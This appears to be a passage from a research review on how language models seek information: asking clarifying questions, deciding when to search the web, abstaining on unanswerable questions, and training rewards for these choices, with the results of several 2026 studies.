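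GPT-5 could thus rarely name three missing facts in advance, but it nearly always obtained enough of them by asking. This is partly because a player who asks one question at a time can use each reply to choose the next, and can still succeed after asking some useless ones. In the logic and gene problems, models with a fixed number of questions often did better when they could spread them over several turns.

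### Noticing a gap and naming the missing fact

What a model writes before its first question gives some indication of whether it will succeed. Huang and colleagues searched this reasoning in the logic tasks for two things. One was a general statement that more information was needed. The other was the share of relevant facts among those the model considered asking about:

R = relevant facts considered / all facts considered

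A fact is relevant if it belongs to the minimal sufficient set. In one task, the set consisted of whether Alice was straightforward and whether she was weary. Qwen3-4B considered asking whether she was weary and noted that it would then need to find out whether she was straightforward. Its first question, whether she was exuberant, was useless, but its second was whether she was straightforward.

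The researchers then estimated how well each feature predicted success, controlling for the model, the number of missing facts, the length of the reasoning and the difficulty of the problem. An increase of one standard deviation in R multiplied the odds of gathering enough facts by about 1.7. For the general statement, the figure was 1.005, which is practically no effect. R also predicted whether a model that had wasted its first question would ask a useful one next, but the general statement did not.

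This is partly a result of the design. The prompt for every task stated in capital letters that the initial facts were insufficient. A model that wrote "I need more information" was repeating what it had just read, so the remark couldn't separate good players from bad ones. Considering the right facts, by contrast, is already part of choosing a question. The result shows that a general awareness of missing information isn't enough for a model to choose the right question, but noticing a gap could still be decisive where nobody points it out.

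Huang and colleagues tested this by removing the reminder for four models. In the logic tasks, Qwen3-4B's sufficiency fell by 14.1 points, while the other three showed no measurable change. In the gene networks, the three smaller models lost between 5.0 and 13.7 points. GPT-5-mini showed no measurable change in either domain, so it seems to have detected the gap without the reminder.

### Recovering from a wrong first question

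Asking an irrelevant question first made little difference to whether models ended up with enough facts. Huang and colleagues compared logic tasks in which the first question was relevant with tasks in which the first was irrelevant and the second relevant. The share of tasks that ended with enough facts differed by at most 5 percentage points for 12 of 14 models, and by at most 10 for the other two.

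The comparison leaves out tasks in which the model missed twice, so it includes only those where the model had already begun to recover. The model also has up to ten turns, so one wasted question does little harm. But persistence seems to matter more as problems get harder. When one fact was missing, models that asked good questions in the first three turns tended to be the most successful (a correlation of 0.60). When three were missing, this correlation disappeared, and the average number of questions predicted success better (0.66).

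In tasks with three missing facts, the researchers tested whether models were stopping too soon by having the program reject any answer given before the model had asked three questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B's sufficiency rose from 27.5 to 53.2 per cent and Qwen3-4B's from 56.0 to 65.7. The rule made no significant difference to gpt-oss-20B at high effort or to GPT-5-mini, which already asked more questions. Stopping early was therefore a large part of Qwen3-30B-A3B's problem, but it still lacked a necessary fact in almost half of the tasks. Each rejection was also a sign that the model needed more information, which an ordinary user wouldn't give.

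### The order of medical questions

In the medical tasks, earlier findings determine which later questions are relevant. With pelvic pain, for example, the right examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Huang and colleagues took 59 decision trees of this kind from textbooks and guidelines, withheld the last few findings on a path, and added questions from other trees as distractions. Without seeing the tree, the model had to ask for the missing findings and choose the right recommendation.

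When three findings were missing, GPT-5-mini chose correctly in 82.0 per cent of cases if it obtained all three in the tree's order and 61.7 per cent if it obtained them in another order. When it obtained only some of them, it scored 52.9 per cent if it followed the order and 25.8 per cent if it didn't. Huang and colleagues conclude that a wrong order lowers accuracy even when the model obtains every necessary finding.

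But the same three findings point to the same recommendation in any order. A wrong order might confuse the model, or the model might not know how doctors investigate this complaint, which would make it more likely both to get the order wrong and to misinterpret the findings. The researchers didn't control the order, so their comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

A further test suggests that medical knowledge accounts for much of the gap. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini all 59 trees, its overall accuracy with three findings missing rose from 55.7 to 88.4 per cent. When it obtained all three findings, it scored 97.9 per cent if the order was right and 93.3 per cent if it was wrong, but the order was wrong in only 15 cases. For gpt-oss-20B the gap remained about 12 points, again with few cases in a wrong order. Giving a model the same findings in two different orders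 would settle whether order itself has an effect.

### Using the replies

A player also has to draw the right conclusion from the replies. Huang and colleagues studied this in Twenty Questions, where models write their own questions and there is no fixed list of missing facts. They measured each question by its expected information gain, which is the amount by which it should reduce uncertainty on average. If H is the uncertainty (entropy) before the question and H′ the uncertainty after the reply, then

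expected information gain = H − E[H′]

where E means the average over possible replies. In the number game with eight candidates, H is 3 bits. "Is it above 4?" always leaves 2 bits, so it removes a third of the uncertainty, while "Is it 6?" removes only 18 per cent on average.

In games about common animals, places, foods and objects, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini asked almost equally informative questions, each of which should have removed about a fifth of the remaining uncertainty. Yet GPT-5 identified 54.1 per cent of the targets and GPT-5-mini 42.3 per cent.

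To separate asking from answering, the researchers gave different models the same completed dialogues and had them only name the target. Stronger models did so more reliably, and since all the models had the same evidence, the differences must come from how they used it. Some failures that look like poor questioning are therefore failures to combine the replies. In Fan and colleagues' games, for example, models often lost even when they had every reply.

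### Rewarding a question for what its answer adds

Training may help models that stop early or ask vague questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) describe CIGAsk, a method that rewards a model for a question according to how much the reply helps. They trained the model mainly on questions about financial tables, such as the one about the operating loss. Most of the unclear questions are ambiguous in the sense above, although Li, Wu and Meng call them underspecified.

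During training, the model talks to a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who knows what the question really means. After each reply, a separate, unchanging copy of the model estimates how likely the right answer is, first with the reply in the conversation and then with the reply deleted. The difference is the counterfactual information gain:

IG = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without the reply)

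"Counterfactual" here refers only to deleting the user's reply, since no evidence is corrected. Suppose the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6. The gain is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and the model receives 0.3 times this amount as a reward. In one example, a model without this training asked for "more context", and the user repeated that the question was about the operating loss. Such a reply would bring little or no reward. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the right figure.

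This reward can improve the questions a model asks, but it has no effect in conversations where the model asks none. Li, Wu and Meng therefore added a separate reward for the decision to ask, based on labels that mark each question as ambiguous or clear.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous question** | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Clear question** | −0.3 | 0 |

Both rewards are added to the usual reward for a correct final answer. The next table shows the results when the researchers left out one or both. The answer score, F1, measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, with a maximum of 1.

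| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Answer score | Score when it asked | Asked if ambiguous (%) | Asked if clear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3 | 26.0 |
| Without information gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| Without the reward for deciding to ask | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
| Without either | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7 | 3.5 |

The reward for deciding to ask affected how often the model asked far more than the reward for information gain did. The information-gain reward mainly improved the answers that followed a question. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.581 and never asked, so about half of the improvement came from ordinary training on correct answers and half from the two additional rewards.

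Prompting alone did much worse. A model that had to ask before every answer scored 0.177, and one that could choose whether to ask did so more often when the question was clear (41.0 per cent) than when it was ambiguous (32.9 per cent).

The trained model still asks for clarification too often. Only 16 per cent of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, about three in five of the conversations in which the model asked for clarification began with a clear question. It asked less often on two sets of general knowledge questions that it had not trained on, 5.6 and 9.4 per cent of the time, and answered about as well as before.

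Li, Wu and Meng also tried scoring the replies with the model being trained instead of the fixed copy. The answer score fell to 0.607, which they attribute to the scoring standard shifting as the model learns. They ran each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) successfully used the model in training as the judge. Their model monitors another model as it handles simulated customer service tasks, and can step in with a question. Its reward is how much the exchange raises the probability of the customer's true goal. They made the simulated customer reveal details only in response to specific questions, because even a vague question would look valuable if the customer volunteered everything.

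An untrained version stepped in 4.2 times per task and slightly lowered the success rate, from 15.4 to 14.9 per cent. After training, it stepped in 1.3 times per task and the success rate rose to 17.8 per cent. Across five models in the customer service role, the average gain was 3.7 per cent. When Deng and colleagues rewarded a high probability after the exchange, regardless of the probability before it, the success rate fell to 12.8 per cent. Such a reward also favours questions asked when the goal is already obvious.

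Neither study tested problems known to require several facts together, and rewarding each reply separately may work less well for these. With the lamp and its two switches, learning the position of the first switch leaves the probability that the lamp is lit at one half. The second question would therefore get all the credit for information gain, although neither answer is useful without the other.

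## Deciding whether to search the web

A chatbot with a search tool has to decide on almost every message whether to answer from what it learned in training, search the web, or decline to answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies leave this choice to the model, so researchers can study it in commercial products without access to the model's internal workings.

### Needing a search and making one

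| | Model searches | Model doesn't search |
|---|---|---|
| **Search needed** | Fee and delay, but a better chance of a right answer | Missed search: a confident wrong answer, or an avoidable "I don't know" |
| **Search not needed** | Needless search: fee, delay and perhaps misleading text | Right answer at no extra cost |

The fee is small. OpenAI and Anthropic charged $10 per 1,000 searches in August 2026, according to Kale (2025), in a revised version of *Look It Up*. To see when a search is worthwhile, suppose that a right answer has value v, a wrong one does harm w, abstaining has value 0 and a search costs c. If the model would be right with probability p from memory and q after a search, searching beats answering from memory when

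(q − p)(v + w) > c

Without a search tool, answering beats abstaining when

p > w / (v + w)

Suppose a search costs one cent, and a model's chance of answering correctly is p = 0.5 from memory and q = 0.9 after a search. The model should search if the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer is more than 2.5 cents. Estimating p and q requires the model to judge the limits of its own knowledge and predict what the web is likely to contain.

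Because p differs between models, a question can require a search from one model but not another. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore defined need separately for each of four small open-weight models. They asked each model 817 factual questions, ten times each, without tools, and counted a search as needed if any of the ten answers was wrong. Then they offered each model a search tool.

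| Model | Needed, searched | Needed, didn't search | Not needed, searched | Not needed, didn't search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69 | 146 | 108 | 494 |
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 153 | 189 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 130 | 122 | 467 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58 | 164 | 104 | 491 |

The models made the wrong choice about whether to search on 31 to 42 per cent of the questions. Never searching would have been wrong on only 26 to 31 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B did search more often when it needed to (on 43 per cent of those questions, compared with 21 per cent of the others), but the difference was much smaller for Qwen3-4B (40 and 34 per cent).

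The test for need is strict, because a model with a 95 per cent chance of being right on each attempt would still have a 40 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in ten. The test also depends only on p, so it counts a search as needed even if searching would not have helped.

### An audit of five commercial products

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested five commercial models with their vendors' own search tools. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, dates they believed were after the models' training had ended. One was which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Another 200 questions covered common knowledge, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question included the option "not enough information".

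The Net Awareness Score (NAS) covers the news questions:

NAS = (aware responses − unaware responses) / news questions

When search is available, a response is "aware" if the model searched and answered correctly. It is "unaware" if the model didn't search and either abstained, answered wrongly, or gave a correct answer with reasoning that another model judged unsound. Other responses, such as a search followed by a wrong answer, count as neutral.

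The Knowledge Integrity Score (KIS) covers the common-knowledge questions:

KIS = (confident correct responses − wasteful responses) / common-knowledge questions

A confident correct response is a right answer with a sound reason and no search. A wasteful response is a search or an abstention. NAS and KIS both range from −1 to 1, and a product needs high scores on both to show that it searches selectively. A product that always searched could score well on NAS but would have a KIS of −1.

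| Model | Searched, news (%) | Searched, common knowledge (%) | Abstained without searching, news (%) | NAS | KIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92 | 1 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90 | 1 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64 | 11 | 29 | −0.15 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 20 | 0 | 47 | −0.51 | 0.80 |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched the web for most of the news questions and almost none of the common-knowledge ones. Their KIS is below 1 mostly because the judge model marked the reasons behind some right answers as unsound. Counting the reasons behind every right answer as sound raises KIS to 0.98 for GPT-5 mini and 0.97 for Grok 4 Fast.

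Mistral Small searched on 39 of the 191 news questions and answered 38 of those correctly. On the other 152, it abstained 90 times, answered correctly 42 times and was wrong 20 times. Its overall accuracy on the news questions was 42 per cent with the search tool, barely higher than the 39 per cent without it. Pathirage and Srijomkwan suggest that the model often detected a gap in its knowledge but didn't search, which in Nelson and Narens's terms would be monitoring without control.

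The prompt may also have contributed. It told models to answer "based on your knowledge" and to search only for current information or obscure facts they didn't know. Mistral may have followed the first part too literally, although Grok searched despite the same instructions. Mistral's abstentions also score no better than wrong answers under NAS, even though an "I don't know" usually does less harm.

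Studies of smaller models' internal activations suggest that a model can represent the need for a tool without acting on it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier to predict whether a task required a tool from the model's activations before it wrote anything. Given one task that required a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the model. It still worked on Llama-3.1-8B when a prompt to reason before acting had severely impaired that model's use of tools. Cheng and colleagues found a similar signal, though it was weaker for factual questions than for arithmetic, and traced most of the wrong choices to the step from signal to action. Such classifiers may detect only that a question is difficult or obscure, rather than the model's judgement of its own knowledge.

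### Words that suggest a search

Of the 200 news questions, 117 contain a cue such as a year, "recent" or "latest", compared with only one of the common-knowledge questions. A program that searched whenever it found such a cue would therefore search on 58 per cent of the news questions and almost none of the common-knowledge ones, without assessing whether it already had the answer.

| Model | Searched, with cue (%) | Searched, no cue (%) | NAS, with cue | NAS, no cue |
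|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98 | 82 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99 | 77 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small | 34 | 2 | −0.28 | −0.81 |

Responding to these words is sensible because a question about something recent is more likely to fall outside a model's training. GPT-5 mini and Grok also searched on about four in five questions without a cue, so they must have used something else as well. That could be another feature of the question, such as an exact price in rupees, rather than an assessment of whether they could answer without searching. Obscure questions about older events would help to distinguish these explanations, especially if the model could answer only some of them without searching. Pathirage and Srijomkwan describe their scores as measures of what triggers a search, not of metacognition in a strict sense.

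The audit has other weaknesses, most of which the researchers found in their own code and data. GPT-5 mini never received the instruction to limit its searches, and Grok's copy of that instruction contained an unrelated sentence about invoices. The code recorded a search in every run of the fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so nobody can tell when it really searched. Claude 3.5 Haiku abstained after 64 per cent of its searches, often because it thought the date was in the future or fictional, which suggests that the search results never reached its final answer. Each model saw each question only once per condition, so the study can't show how much a model's decisions vary when the question is repeated.

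Some of the questions are faulty too. A few refer to "the article" without identifying it, and the answer key is wrong for at least one. Others are easy to guess. When models without search chose to answer a news question, they were right 69 to 79 per cent of the time, whereas random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. These flaws make the exact scores unreliable, but they can't easily explain why two products searched for about 90 per cent of the questions in one set and 1 per cent in the other.

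### Questions about current facts

Kale tested GPT-5 mini and three other models on 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, such as who currently runs a certain company. The models could search up to twice, and the prompt did not encourage them to.

| Model | Searched (%) | Right answer (%) | Right answer with a separate Google search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
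| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0 | 60.8 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5 | 92.1 | 71.4 | 90.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9 | 66.2 | 88.1 |

Most of the errors came after a search. GPT-5 failed to search on 7.9 per cent of the questions but got 28.6 per cent wrong, so nearly three-quarters of its errors were of this kind. Human annotators traced most such errors to badly worded queries or poor sources. The last column shows the results when a program always searched Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results. The large improvement shows how much depends on how well the search is done, once the model has decided to make one. Words such as "currently", which Kale included as cues, may also partly explain the high search rates.

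Another 783 questions asked about older facts with an explicit date. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of these, or 87 per cent, almost as often as on the questions about current facts. It was right on 79 per cent of the questions it chose not to search. When Kale disabled the tool, it was right on only 36 per cent of the questions it had searched. Searching corrected 295 wrong answers and made 33 right ones wrong. Despite its high search rate, Haiku therefore tended to search when it couldn't answer correctly without the tool. The published counts for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 conflict with their reported accuracy, so the same analysis isn't possible for them.

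Kale also concludes that access to search makes models overconfident. For GPT-5, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy rose from 0.10 to 0.17 with search. But GPT-5 was right 90.7 per cent of the time with search, so the gap would have been only 0.093 even if it had always claimed certainty. Unless the two figures come from different questions, GPT-5 must sometimes have been underconfident.

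### How much products differ

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 real users' prompts to four models released between February and May 2026. When a model searched, they also had it answer the same prompt with search disabled. Other language models scored the answers out of 5.

| Model | Prompts searched | Factuality with search | Factuality without search, same prompts |
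|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Claude searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat on the same prompts. Searching made its answers slightly more complete but less factual and less relevant, so many of its searches were probably unnecessary. For the other three models, searching improved factuality by at least half a point.

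When the models chose not to search, their answers scored higher still, and Amani and colleagues infer that models are good at judging when they don't need a search. But those prompts may have been easier. The researchers never made a model search on a prompt it had answered without searching, so they can't tell how many useful searches GPT-5.3-chat missed.

The hidden instructions a company gives a model can also change how often it searches. When Amani and colleagues gave o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. Giving GPT-5.3-chat the instructions for o4-mini raised its count only from 140 to 169, so most of the difference in how often the two search comes from the models themselves.

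A search rate measured through a company's programming interface may not reflect how often its chatbot searches for users. In conversations that users donated to the study, Claude searched on only 2.6 per cent of turns. This rate isn't directly comparable with the experiment's, because the donated conversations include follow-up messages and older models, whereas the experiment used only opening messages.

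### Questions that no search can answer

Sometimes the right response is to abstain, however good the search tool is. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, of three kinds:

- The answer is unknown: who won the 2030 football World Cup?
- The question has a false premise: how many eggs do tigers lay?
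- The question is underspecified: what is the capital of Georgia? (It could mean the country or the American state.)

Researchers matched unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and subject, such as how many cubs a tiger has. Nine models attempted every question with and without a tool that let them search Wikipedia up to ten times. On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, but lowered the share of correct abstentions on the unanswerable ones from about 54 to 48 per cent. A request for clarification counted as an abstention.

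More than half of this fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8 to 27.5 per cent. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. For most of the models, then, search helped on answerable questions much more than it hurt on unanswerable ones. The larger problem is that they answered about half of the unanswerable questions even without search, including nearly three-quarters of the underspecified ones.

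Xie, Gopinath and colleagues also measured the cost of each correct response, counting a correct abstention as correct. If a model writes G tokens, reads X tokens, makes S searches and gives K correct responses over the whole set, then

tokens per correct response = (G + 0.25X + 500S) / K

Search doubled this measure on average, from 382 to 765. The measure shows when extra searches are no longer worthwhile, but it treats a confident wrong answer the same as an unnecessary "I don't know", giving no credit for either.

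How often models abstained varied greatly with what the search returned. When the retrieved documents contained only signs that a question was unanswerable, models abstained in about nine cases out of ten or more. When they contained only text that seemed to support an answer, models abstained in fewer than one in five. The documents don't necessarily explain the whole difference, because some questions may be both easier to recognise as unanswerable and better documented. Adding artificial documents with signs of unanswerability to the collection raised correct abstentions by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search seldom found them. Telling models that they could abstain raised correct abstentions by 10 points, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

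In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 889 unanswerable multi-step questions. One such question might ask for the birthplace of the captain who won the 2030 World Cup. To succeed, a model had to decline, ask for clarification or qualify its answer for the right reason. Nine of ten models did worse with search than without it. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 39.6 to 26.8 per cent and GPT-5.4 from 28.5 to 25.2, while the best model, Qwen3.5-397B, improved from 41.4 to 42.9.

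With search, eight of the ten models invented answers to a smaller share of the questions. Many runs instead used up all eight permitted searches without giving a final response, which counts as a failure and can't happen without a search tool. Claude Sonnet 5 did this on 23.3 per cent of the questions. GPT-5.4 almost never did, but it answered 72.7 per cent of the questions as if nothing were wrong with them.

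When models declined to answer, they gave the right reason 85 to 98 per cent of the time, and Xie, Sun and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is committing to a non-answer. But these figures exclude the runs in which a model answered, so they can't establish that it had noticed the problem in those runs. Runs in which the retrieved documents already contained enough to show that the question had no answer provide better evidence. GLM-5.1 kept searching and then answered anyway in 42 per cent of them.

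All the models did worst on underspecified questions, with at most 11.6 per cent correct. A web search can find the capitals of both the country and the US state called Georgia, but only the user knows which one they meant, so the model needs to ask them instead of searching.

### When the search tool reports that it found nothing

An ordinary search tool returns its best matches even if none of them is relevant. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens when the tool instead reports that it found nothing reliable. They removed the articles containing the answers to 557 questions from a copy of Wikipedia. In some runs the tool returned the usual irrelevant passages, and in others a message beginning "No reliable results were found for this query." They also tried the ordinary tool with an instruction to answer "unknown" when there was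 no supporting evidence. The table shows how often four of the models abstained on 257 of the questions.

| Model | Ordinary tool (%) | Tool reports failure (%) | Ordinary tool with instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4 | 99.6 | 33.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 24.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 11.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 21.4 |

The two strongest models almost never abstained, even after the tool reported failure. But a model may remember the answers to these questions. After a failed search, Opus 5.5 gave the right answer from memory 46.3 per cent of the time and a wrong or hedged one equally often. Whether it should have abstained depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, being right half the time is no worse than always abstaining.

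The instruction made Opus abstain more, but mostly on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Its abstentions rose by 21 points, while correct answers from memory fell by 19 points and wrong or hedged ones by only 2. Opus was following the instruction, which required evidence rather than confidence. More abstention on questions like these therefore doesn't prove that a model has become better at recognising what it doesn't know.

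### Training models to search only when needed

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers tends to make models search too much. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *SAAS* that a small model trained this way was searching on nearly every question after 50 training steps. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had already found enough evidence. Adding a fixed penalty for each search made the model stop making searches it needed, and its accuracy collapsed.

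Their alternative is to work out during training whether the model needs a search. For each question, it makes several attempts without search and several with it. If enough attempts without search succeed, the question doesn't need one. If none of them succeeds but some with search do, it does. In all other cases the need is undetermined. The reward is

R = F1 − α × (excess searches)

where F1 is again the answer score and α sets the size of the penalty. If the question needs no search, every search is in excess. If it needs one, only searches beyond the smallest number that produced a right answer are. Undetermined questions carry no penalty, and neither do wrong answers, so a model can't gain by guessing instead of searching. The penalty begins only after the model has learned to search well.

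The method has to repeat this comparison throughout training because the model's knowledge changes. The share of questions it could answer without search rose from 12.7 per cent at step 100 to 24.3 per cent at step 300.

Across seven sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.7 per cent accuracy with 0.97 searches per question. The most accurate other method reached 49.8 per cent but used 2.19 searches per question. The model searched least on TriviaQA (0.56 times per question), where it could answer more than half of the questions without searching, and most on MuSiQue (1.30 times), where it could answer fewer than a tenth. Part of that difference is because MuSiQue questions require several facts.

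A model that answers correctly after a search may still have relied on memory. *Search-G1* (2026) therefore jointly rewards searching when the model could not have answered otherwise and relying on what it found. It estimates reliance by how much deleting the evidence affects the answer. Models must also decide when to stop searching. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026), six agents worked on difficult research questions. Useful evidence often appeared early, but the agents tended to keep searching, and more searching was only weakly related to better answers.

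None of this teaches a model to abstain if it is rewarded only for right answers. Search-R1, an earlier model trained this way, abstained on fewer than 1 per cent of Chandradevan and colleagues' questions after its search tool reported failure. In 72 per cent of its wrong answers in that test, its reasoning described findings that no search had returned. Tang and colleagues' method also gives no reward for "I don't know", so the model has no incentive to abstain on unanswerable questions.

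A training method can compare a model's attempts with and without search after both have finished, but a deployed model has to predict how much searching will help before it sees any results. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods for information seeking, lists this prediction as an open problem, particularly when the cost of searching and the quality of sources change.

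## Revision compared with robustness to rewording and irrelevant text

Unlike a correction, a withdrawn clue or a search result, a contextual perturbation leaves the evidence as it was, and a robust model keeps giving the right answer. If E is the evidence before a change, E′ the evidence after it and a(E) the answer that E supports, then

perturbation: E′ = E, so a(E′) = a(E)

revision: E′ ≠ E, and a(E′) may or may not equal a(E)

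A model should keep its answer after a perturbation, such as rewording or added irrelevant text, but after a revision it has to work out whether its answer should change. The model isn't told which of the two it faces, so it must first judge whether the new text is evidence.

A model can score well on robustness to irrelevant text without ever revising its answer. In the number game, a model that ignored everything after the original four clues would be unaffected by the host's irrelevant remark that it is raining. But it would also keep answering 6 after the host said that the answer to "above 4" was really "no", which changes the evidence.

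### Three perturbations of the games

Fan and colleagues changed their question-and-answer games in three ways. First, they used language models to rewrite the abstract rules as situations from education, healthcare, transport, manufacturing or law, so that the points of a graph might become patients in a contact network. Second, they inserted irrelevant sentences into the rules and meaningless fragments into the program's replies. Third, they put the full history of another, randomly chosen game in the conversation before the new one.

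The table gives the percentage of games solved by the four models that took every test. The rewording figures are averages over the five difficulty levels.

| Model | Original game | Reworded | Noise inserted | Another game's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 43.67 | 43.29 | 40.34 | 44.39 |
| Deepseek-3.2 | 45.49 | 44.02 | 44.19 | 45.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.17 | 47.01 | 42.84 | 49.66 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 74.21 | 69.11 | 70.30 | 77.47 |

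Two other models played only the reworded games, where Gemini-2.5-flash lost 6.9 points and Claude-4.5 lost 2.4. Qwen3-max, Deepseek-3.2 and GPT-5.4 all lost less on average than Claude, although Fan and colleagues call Claude the most stable model under rewording. Some of the losses may have occurred because a language model made the rules less clear when it rewrote them.

The old game's history did no harm, and Gemini-3.1-pro gained 3.26 points, possibly because the old history contains examples of correctly formatted questions and answers. Gemini lost 316 games to format errors, more than the roughly 77 games it gained. Fan and colleagues infer that models can usually recognise where a new game begins. A harder test would use the history of the same game with a different hidden number, because the old clues would then look just like the current ones.

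To compare the perturbations with a corrected reply and with the deletion of replies that the model judged needless, we can average the changes over the four models. For noise, the average loss is

(3.33 + 1.30 + 6.33 + 3.91) / 4 = 3.7 points

The average success rate without noise was 53.1 per cent, so the relative loss is 3.7 / 53.1, or 7.0 per cent. The same calculation for the other tests gives:

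| Change to the game | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another game's history | 53.1 | 54.3 | +1.2 | +2.3% |
| Rewording | 53.1 | 50.9 | −2.3 | −4.3% |
| Noise | 53.1 | 49.4 | −3.7 | −7.0% |
| Corrected reply | 53.1 | 42.6 | −10.5 | −19.8% |
| Deletion of "needless" replies | 53.6 | 34.5 | −19.1 | −35.6% |

The baseline for deletion is different because the models began with a complete list of replies instead of asking their own questions. This hardly affects the average loss, which would still be just under 19 points if measured from the ordinary games. It affects the losses of individual models more, because some did better with the complete list and others did worse.

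Each of the four models lost between two and four times as many points after a correction as it did with noise. This comparison also partly makes up for the revision test's lack of a control with a harmless interruption. Noise adds extra text throughout the game and lowers scores by 3.7 points, so extra text alone probably explains no more than about a third of the 10.5 points lost after a correction. Some of the rest may come from games lost before the correction.

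### Paraphrases and changes of meaning

In the games, the perturbations and the correction differ in many ways besides whether the evidence changes. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, made a closer comparison by editing short passages to either preserve or change what they supported. Their agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, searches for passages, reads them, checks claims against them and answers questions with its sources.

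The researchers trained the agent by returning to saved decision points, having it take a different action and comparing how the two runs ended. They compared this agent with one trained only by ordinary reinforcement learning. They tested eight separately trained copies of each agent on every pair of original and edited texts, with 300 pairs for each kind of edit.

| Edit | Right response | Ordinary training (%) | With replayed decisions (%) |
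|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same answer | 85.58 | 92.21 |
| Irrelevant text added | Same answer | 91.04 | 93.83 |
| Evidence deleted | Find other support or report a gap | 63.46 | 74.83 |
| Relation changed | Follow the change | 58.83 | 69.38 |
| Scope changed | Follow the change | 50.58 | 62.25 |
| Value changed | Follow the change | 60.96 | 71.00 |

The agent trained with replayed decisions succeeded on 92.21 per cent of paraphrases but on an average of 69.36 per cent across the four kinds of edit that changed the meaning. Training with replays raised the scores in every row, so it can't have worked merely by making the agent readier to change its answers, which would have lowered the scores in the first two rows.

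The amount of text that changes is a poor guide to whether the answer should change. A paraphrase may alter nearly every word and leave the answer the same, but a small edit can change it. In one pair, the original passage states that Nila Voss founded an observatory, and the edited passage states that Voss *funded* it and Tomas Reed founded it. The agent trained with replays switched its answer to Reed, while another trained agent still named Voss.

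An agent can fail on these edits even when it gives up its old answer. One edit changed a statement that none of six sensors passed calibration to a statement that not all of them did. Asked whether none had passed, the agent trained with replays replied that some had. It was right to give up the old answer, but the edited statement doesn't establish that any sensor passed. The other agent kept the old answer. Both replies count as failures, so the 69.36 per cent doesn't distinguish failing to notice a change from misunderstanding it.

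The scoring was also somewhat stricter for some of the edits that changed the meaning. When a relation, scope or value changed, the agent's answer and cited passage both had to reflect the change. For a paraphrase, the agent had to give the same supported answer to both versions. This difference may explain part of the 23-point gap, but probably not most of it, because the gap is also wide for deleted evidence, where the agent could succeed by reporting that the text no longer settled the question.

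### Remarks that name a wrong answer

In BeliefTrack, a model lists the hypotheses that still fit the evidence. Here the order was reversed, and Qwen3.5-9B failed more often with irrelevant text than with a correction. In the circuit task, it failed 95.4 per cent of the cases with irrelevant text and 62.7 per cent of those with a correction. In rule discovery, the rates were 83.7 and 60.0 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B failed almost every case of both kinds, so we can't tell from its results which is harder.

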